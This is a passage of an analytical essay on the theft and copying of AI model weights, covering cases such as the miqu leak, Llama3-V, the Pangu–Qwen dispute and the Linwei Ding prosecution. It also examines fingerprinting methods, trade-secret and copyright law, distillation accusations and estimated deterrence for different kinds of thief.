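On 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, outsiders trying to work out the model's origin noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one test. Some people also read its name as short for "Mistral quantized", meaning compressed. These clues pointed to Mistral but didn't show how the file had leaked. Some users suspected that the company had leaked it on purpose.

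Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and described the file as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had therefore traced the leak at least as far as one customer's staff. It may have identified the customer from the watermark, but Mensch didn't explain how he knew. If Mistral had supplied only a few customers, it could also have asked them.

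Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee. He left a comment on Hugging Face that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that the site remove the file. This response took little effort, and the loss was probably small. The Decoder reported that miqu matched or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model in most tests, but Mensch was already hinting at something better. Removing the file would also have achieved little, because another user had already published a decompressed version.

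### Open-weight models under another name

Developers can copy an open-weight model without stealing it, so the usual complaint is that they presented someone else's work as their own or ignored the licence.

On 29 May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, a model that can answer questions about pictures. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, the developers claimed that it cost less than $500 to train and performed about as well as the leading closed models. A GitHub user called pzc163 soon posted a long list of similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. Yicai Global reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file.

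Those similarities could have come from borrowing the design without the weights. Two of the developers at first admitted only that "our architecture is very similar", the South China Morning Post reported. Better evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, said in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that his colleagues had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and never published the data. Llama3-V could also read the slips, and it made the same mistakes as Tsinghua's model.

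Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because independent models give the same answer whenever both are right. Suppose two independent models each misread 20 of 100 characters, and each misread character has ten equally plausible wrong readings. On average, the models would have four misread characters in common and 0.4 identical wrong readings. An exact copy would share all 20 errors. In practice, some characters are hard for every model, so independent models would share more than 0.4 errors, but still far fewer than 20. The bamboo slips unintentionally worked like the secret questions that some owners insert into their models.

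BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* adds that the differences between the two models' weights looked like random noise with an average near zero. If so, someone may have added noise to hide the copying, though this is a weak source for a serious charge. Noise would have been a poor disguise anyway. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added it to the embeddings of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, which are the rows of numbers that represent word fragments:

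| Size of the noise relative to the weights | Score on a test of general knowledge | Strength of the match with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.1% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 24.9% | 93.1% |

Each question on the test has four possible answers, so a score of 25% is no better than guessing. The noise ruined the model long before it hid the model's origin.

ModelBest confirmed the bamboo-slip result on 2 June, four days after the release. The Llama3-V team took the model down, and the two students apologised. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, condemned the plagiarism, and Liu told a reporter that it would be "a great virtue" if the students made amends, according to TechNode (2024). Attribution was easy here because the developers wanted credit for the model and had put their names on it.

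#### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute the following year was much harder to settle. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), introduced the PDF test mentioned earlier, which plots the spread of the attention weights across layers. For the four kinds of attention weights, the correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

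Yoon and colleagues suggest that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, copying parts of the finished model into a larger one with many experts and then training it further. As a check, they examined a model that Alibaba had openly made this way from a smaller Qwen model, and its curves also stayed close to the original's. After feedback from other developers, the group looked at more weights. *LLM Fingerprint*, its project page, reports that the attention biases, constants the model adds during its calculations, also followed nearly identical patterns. These biases were a distinctive feature of Qwen's design.

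HonestAGI also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (Zhang, 2025). The line does not prove that Huawei copied Qwen's weights, because a developer can run its own weights with someone else's published code.

On 5 July, Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. In a statement quoted by The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), it said it had developed Pangu independently on Huawei's own chips, followed open-source licences and marked the borrowed code. The statement explains the copyright line but not the similar weights.

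Some commentators on Chinese forums reasonably objected that the spread of the weights can't prove copying. Each curve has only one value per layer, and neighbouring layers often have similar values, so two unrelated curves can look alike by chance. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 between different models in the Qwen series, so a score of 0.927 is less exceptional than it seems next to the range of 0.3–0.7.

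The method did perform best in Shao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier. But Zhang and Goldstein point out that the models tested there included no enlarged ones, and Pangu would be an enlarged model if the accusation were true.

Further evidence came from an even less reliable source, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu. *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models* (dworks) relays the writer's post, which alleged that another team at Huawei had renamed other companies' models. An insider could have written the post, but so could anyone who had read the earlier accusation. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

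Pangu and Qwen were both public, so anyone could have run a stricter test. However, the two models divide text into different word fragments, which some tests can't handle, though newer ones can. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the fragments and embeddings of a small Qwen model and trained it again. After 1.6 billion fragments of training, their test found no significant match, but after 3.3 billion the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, because the rest of the model had pushed the new embeddings back into something like the old arrangement. *Spanner* (2026) describes another test that works across different sets of fragments and recognised 58 of 60 related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

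Zhang and Goldstein nevertheless list Pangu among models "of unclear origin". Bin Adil and Aamir blame this uncertainty on how such disputes are investigated. People argued about the 0.927 score for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation. In their view, the known cases came to light because somebody with the right skills happened to spend a weekend on them. An owner that relies on outsiders may get an accusation within days and still have no answer a year later.

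### No confirmed theft from a frontier developer

Meta and Mistral had both given their weights to outsiders before the leaks. A developer that keeps its weights to itself gives a thief fewer opportunities. A news search in early December 2026 found no confirmed theft of a frontier laboratory's weights, though it would miss any theft that the owner hadn't noticed or disclosed.

In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, rather than theft of the model's weights. It had offered the model to only about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), a group got in through an outside supplier's systems and had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably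 had access.

The group could use the model but didn't have its weights. Its questions still went to the computers that served Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic could look for them in usage records and close the accounts. Anthropic could do neither if a thief ran a stolen copy on their own computers. Even so, the incident became public through a press report.

Accusations of distillation are also common, and they don't involve stolen weights either. The campaigns that US agencies described in September 2026 targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) records a former Mistral employee's allegation, made in August 2025, that the company had distilled its latest model from one by DeepSeek and presented the result as its own achievement. Whether or not it is true, the allegation shows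 that a former employee can raise a suspicion that outsiders would have struggled to form from the model's answers alone.

### How many hidden copies would fit the same record

Excluding Pangu, whose origin is disputed, the record contains four copies. The people sharing the NovelAI and LLaMA files identified them, and Mistral and ModelBest confirmed the origin of the other two within days. All four were public. A company or an intelligence service that used a stolen model privately would not appear in the record, so these cases are not evidence that copies are easy to find.

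Suppose N more copies are in private use, and each has an independent chance d of having come to light by now. The chance that none has come to light is (1 − d)ᴺ. The last column of the table gives the highest d for which that chance is at least 5%.

| Hidden copies (N) | All copies | Share of copies that are known | Highest plausible chance of finding a hidden copy (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | Any |
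| 1 | 5 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 14 | 29% | 26% |
| 100 | 104 | 4% | 3% |

All four rows fit the known cases equally well. Investigators could be excellent at finding hidden copies and have missed a single one by bad luck, but they must be very poor at it if they have missed 100. Choosing between the rows would require knowing the number of hidden copies from another source. The lack of known covert thefts can therefore support either a developer's belief that its security works or a pessimist's belief that nobody would notice a theft.

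The short times to identification are similarly misleading because they start when someone uploaded the file. According to Mensch's post, Mistral finished miqu's initial training the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the customer's employee could have had a copy for up to four months before anyone outside knew. For a frontier model, that might be most of the time a stolen copy is worth having.

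A published copy may still go unrecognised. Miqu came close to GPT-4, Llama3-V supposedly cost $500, and Pangu came from one of China's largest companies, so each attracted scrutiny. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face don't state which model they derive from. Most of those models' developers probably have nothing to hide, but an unremarkable copy among them could go unnoticed for years. Specialists also make mistakes about parentage. *Spanner* points out that the notes to a collection built for testing methods of tracing parentage name a different parent for an Nvidia model than the model's own description does.

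Experiments could measure the missing detection rate more directly than waiting for more leaks. A developer could have one team secretly run 20 marked copies of an old model, some on rented servers and some behind a public chatbot, and ask another team to find them. If the second team found three, its detection rate would be 15% against people who hide copies as well as the first team did, though a state intelligence service would probably hide them better.

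## From a recognised copy to a punished thief

A match between two models shows that they share an origin, but not who took the weights. The company running the copy may have hired the thief, bought the file from a broker, or downloaded it without asking where it came from. Even a watermark only narrows the search to the people who could have accessed a particular copy.

To identify the thief, investigators need evidence from outside the model. The developer's access logs show which accounts opened or copied the files, if the developer kept them and the thief couldn't edit them. Colleagues and business partners may know what the thief was planning. Payments can connect a seller to a buyer, or a suspect to rented chips, though cryptocurrency and front companies make this harder. An intelligence service may intercept a message about the theft but refuse to reveal its methods in open court,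 so prosecutors may be unable to convict the thief even when the government is sure who it is.

Thefts of ordinary trade secrets leave the same kinds of evidence, and a recent one took place at an AI developer.

### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. The indictment described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He allegedly evaded Google's monitoring software by pasting the files' contents into the notes program on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading the PDFs.

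The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages of documents describing the chips, networking equipment and software of the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The case did not concern the weights of any model.

Ding meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In November 2023 he presented his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. One of the company's documents described Google's computing platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The following month, another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work in the United States.

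Jones reported for The Register that Google became aware of the activity only in December 2023, about 18 months after the first upload and seven months after the last. Cyberhaven, a company that sells software for catching such insiders, adds that Google noticed some risky uploads that month but discovered the larger pattern only 20 days later, after Ding had given notice. A thief with an 18-month head start could have used a stolen frontier model until after free models had caught up with it.

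Model weights might have been easier to notice than the 2,000 pages Ding took. Even at a generous one megabyte a page, those come to two gigabytes, and a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is a thousand times larger. In other respects the case was unusually easy, and once Google looked, it hardly had to work out who was responsible. Ding had uploaded the files to Google's own cloud service, he lived in California, and he had told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

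#### Proving a theft without proving a state's involvement

Police arrested Ding in March 2024. On 29 January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not prove this and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

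MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons. Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. At most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors had his files, travel dates and application to a Chinese talent programme, but still couldn't connect him to a state. They would probably find it harder to connect a careful intelligence officer to one.

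The seven theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, for a maximum of 70 years in prison. The judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

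Other thieves have received harsher sentences. According to the Justice Department, the engineer Chenguang Gong got 46 months in prison, $77,408 in restitution and a $100,000 fine after transferring more than 3,600 files, including secrets about missile detection. Chhabria may have been lenient partly because he thought little of Ding's methods. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A would-be thief who knows about these cases should expect a few years in prison at most, whatever the statutory maximum.

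### Does the law protect weights?

Copyright is the usual legal tool against piracy, but it is unclear whether it covers model weights. American copyright law requires a human author and at least a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory and held that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. So the $490 million it cost to train Grok 4 doesn't help its weights qualify for protection.

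A developer could argue that its engineers made creative choices when they selected the training data, designed the architecture and decided which answers to reward. It could also point out that courts protect compiled programs, which are long strings of numbers that a machine produced. But a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote. Weights have no such source text, since no engineer chose any of the trillion numbers or could have predicted them. This objection is strong, but the question is unsettled. The code that runs the model is easier to protect than the weights.

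Owners have used copyright anyway. Meta and NovelAI sent takedown notices to GitHub without first having to win a lawsuit. A separate European Union right protects investment in databases, but it covers collections of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

Trade secret law fits better. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The weights of a closed model meet both conditions if the developer's security is reasonable. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired the secret improperly, or used it when they knew or should have known that someone else had acquired it improperly. Building a similar model independently is legal, so the owner still needs the tests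 that distinguish a copied model from one built independently.

#### When the secret is out

Information that is widely known can't be a trade secret. In 1999, DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, appeared on the internet, and the group that licensed the DVD encryption sued people who had posted it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against one of them, partly because the program had probably spread too widely to count as a secret by the time the order was made.

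The original thief remains liable after a leak, because the weights were secret when he took them. But the owner may have no claim against a company that downloads the leaked weights a month later. Trade secret law is therefore more useful against private copies, which are hard to find, than against public ones, which anyone can recognise. Copyright would fill that gap if it covered weights, since publishing a work without permission doesn't end its copyright.

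#### What one stolen model is worth in court

| US law | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Covers weights? | Unsettled | Yes, while they are secret |
| Damages without proof of loss | $750 to $150,000 per work | None fixed by law |
| Damages with proof | The owner's loss and the infringer's profits | The owner's loss and the thief's gain, or a reasonable royalty, up to tripled |
| After a public leak | Continues | May end |

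Lawsuits against file-sharers were frightening because of statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving a loss. The total depends on the number of works infringed, regardless of what each cost to make. A frontier model would probably count as one work, so a court could award at most $150,000, less than a quarter of what the Boston student owed for 30 songs. To claim statutory damages for an unpublished work, the owner must also have registered it before the infringement began, which a secretive developer may not want to do.

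Trade secret damages have no such ceiling. If a competitor wilfully and maliciously used stolen weights and gained $100 million from them, a court could award $300 million. But the developer has to prove the amount. An expert would have to estimate how many customers it lost because of the copy and how many it would have lost anyway to free models.

### Thieves whom a court can't reach

American trade secret law applies to conduct abroad if someone did something in the United States to further the theft. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, in 2017, nine years after Hytera began hiring engineers who brought Motorola's documents and code with them. In 2024 an appeals court upheld about $407 million in trade secret damages, including for sales outside the United States, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. The case is a good precedent for a developer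 whose foreign competitor sells a stolen model to Americans. A competitor with no American customers or assets could ignore such a judgment. The developer might then sue in the competitor's country. Chinese law, for example, allows damages of up to five times the loss in serious trade secret cases, but the developer would need evidence that a Chinese court would accept.

Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits. For this reason, in 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claim against Russia over the theft of its emails. Prosecutors can charge individual officers, who then avoid countries that might extradite them. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine secrets, travelled to Belgium in 2018, where police arrested him. A US court sentenced him to 20 years, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

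The US government can impose sanctions without an arrest or a trial. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

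On 19 October the government used the act against Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that one of them, the investment firm MiraclePlus, had supplied the company with seed capital. The government froze the entities' assets within US jurisdiction and barred Americans from investing in them. It did not have to show that MiraclePlus had taken anything itself. Such sanctions could cost an investment firm that wants American money far more than Ding's fine, but they would matter little to a company that has no dealings with Americans.

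### Distillation as a test of the later links

More recently, model owners have accused large Chinese developers by name of distilling their models, and have asked their own government to act. Distillation does not involve taking weights, but these cases give some indication of what happens once an owner has a suspect abroad.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to two US senators. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

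That is about 1,150 exchanges per account in 45 days, or 26 a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. A single account would hardly have stood out, so the evidence lay in what many accounts had in common. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists similar registration and payment details among the signs US agencies recommend looking for.

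Those agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published their own accusations on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had targeted. They believed the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. As in Ding's case, investigators found it easier to identify a company than to show that a government was involved.

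#### Denials and penalties

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. DeepSeek had earlier said that its V3 model learned from ordinary web pages and that the company had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ministry also called distillation a widespread practice in both countries, according to CSET's summary of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

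The accusations had led to few formal penalties by late 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put none of the companies on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts sales of American technology to foreign firms. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass a bill against model theft and the government to use the list. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction that November.

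The companies could still suffer in other ways. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a delay would hurt it more than most fines. But chip restrictions affect Chinese developers whether or not they have distilled anyone's model, so they give a company little reason to stop distilling. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the use of distillation in China is broadening.

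These cases are poor evidence about how easily an owner would detect stolen weights, since Anthropic could count the exchanges only because they all passed through its own servers. They are better evidence about what would happen after detection. Even with the accounts, the dates and the support of three government agencies, American developers had not obtained a penalty against the companies they accused.

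### Indictments and the 2015 agreement

Governments have also tried to deter other governments from stealing trade secrets. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property over the internet for commercial advantage.

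FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the 72 suspected Chinese groups it followed had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The indictment came at the right time to have done so, but Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and prosecuting corrupt officers, some of whom may have been hacking for private clients.

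FireEye could count only the break-ins it discovered. If Chinese hackers had become more careful, and the share FireEye discovered had dropped from 60% to 20%, its count would have fallen by two thirds even if the number of break-ins had stayed the same. FireEye thought the remaining attacks were more focused and harder to notice.

Any improvement did not last. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still breaking into American companies' networks to steal their secrets. In 2025, after a series of sanctions, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* still described Chinese state-backed hackers as among the most persistent threats to national security. The NSA (2026) joined a warning about another China-linked group in August 2026.

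On the most favourable reading, a public indictment and a credible threat of sanctions reduced commercial hacking for two or three years. Even a reduction that short would be useful, since stolen weights lose much of their value within months. However, the 2015 agreement covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a government could take a frontier model for its army or intelligence service without breaking the agreement.

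### Expected penalties for five thieves

Becker's condition requires comparing the expected penalty for stealing weights with the thief's gain. Nobody has measured the probabilities needed for this comparison, so all the figures below are assumptions. Each percentage is the chance that a link succeeds if all the previous links have succeeded. Enforcement means that a court or government imposes a penalty on a culprit it has named.

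| Thief | Detection | Identification | Attribution | Enforcement | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological leaker | 95–100% | 95–100% | 20–70% | 50–90% | 9–63% |
| Seller of access | 50–90% | 50–90% | 30–80% | 10–60% | 0.8–39% |
| Competitor | 30–80% | 50–95% | 80–95% | 10–80% | 1–58% |
| Company using it privately | 1–15% | 50–90% | 70–95% | 50–90% | 0.2–12% |
| State | 10–60% | 10–60% | 50–90% | 5–30% | 0.03–10% |

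The leaker's chance of detection is high because outsiders noticed the public leaks described earlier almost at once, and his chance of attribution is lower because people rarely published a name. The competitor's range for enforcement is wide because it covers companies both with and without American customers. The low figure for private detection assumes that only a few employees know about the theft. The last column multiplies all the low figures together and then all the high ones, so it exaggerates the likely spread.

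The gains and penalties are equally rough estimates. If a year in prison is as bad as losing $500,000, Ding's punishment was equivalent to losing about $0.7 million and Gong's to about $2.1 million, and the leaker can expect a similar penalty. His gain is the amount someone would have to pay him not to leak. A competitor gains up to $490 million, the cost of training Grok 4, and its penalty is three times its gain. For a company using the model privately, the lower estimate of the gain is the $450,000 a year calculated earlier, and the lower estimate of the penalty is three times the $2 million a year it would have paid the developer.

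| Thief | Gain | Penalty if imposed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological leaker | $0.1–1 million | $0.7–2.1 million | $63,000–1.3 million |
| Seller of access | $1–10 million | $2–20 million | $15,000–7.8 million |
| Competitor | $50–490 million | $150 million–1.47 billion | $1.8–850 million |
| Company using it privately | $0.45–5 million | $6–20 million | $11,000–2.3 million |
| State | $490 million–5 billion | $10–500 million | $2,500–49 million |

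For every thief except the state, the range of expected penalties overlaps the range of gains, so these assumptions can't settle whether the law would deter him. They are more useful for finding the link that matters most. The next table uses the midpoint of every range, then repeats the calculation as if the weakest link always succeeded. A thief who cares only about the average outcome is deterred if the expected penalty is at least 100% of the gain.

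| Thief | Expected penalty as a share of gain | Weakest link | Share if that link were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological leaker | 76% | Attribution | 169% |
| Seller of access | 19% | Enforcement | 54% |
| Competitor | 47% | Enforcement | 105% |
| Company using it privately | 15% | Detection | 193% |
| State | 0.1% | Enforcement | 0.8% |

Marking each copy would help most against someone who publishes the stolen model, because everyone can already see the leak and the owner needs to learn whose copy it was. Marks and fingerprints would help much less against a company that uses the model privately, because the owner would have to rely on an informant or notice the original theft.

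The competitor's expected penalty depends mainly on where it does business. With an 80% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is 84% of the gain, and with a 10% chance it is about 10%. A seller of access is hard to deter even if a court can always reach him, because he may have spent or hidden the money. The model's owner can still have the seller's service shut down, which removes his future income whether or not he pays a fine.

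Better tracing would do little to deter a state. Even if all four links were certain, the midpoint penalty of $255 million would be only 9% of the midpoint gain of about $2.7 billion. To change that, other governments would have to threaten something much more severe than the sanctions and indictments they have used so far, and be willing to carry out the threat on evidence they might not be able to publish.
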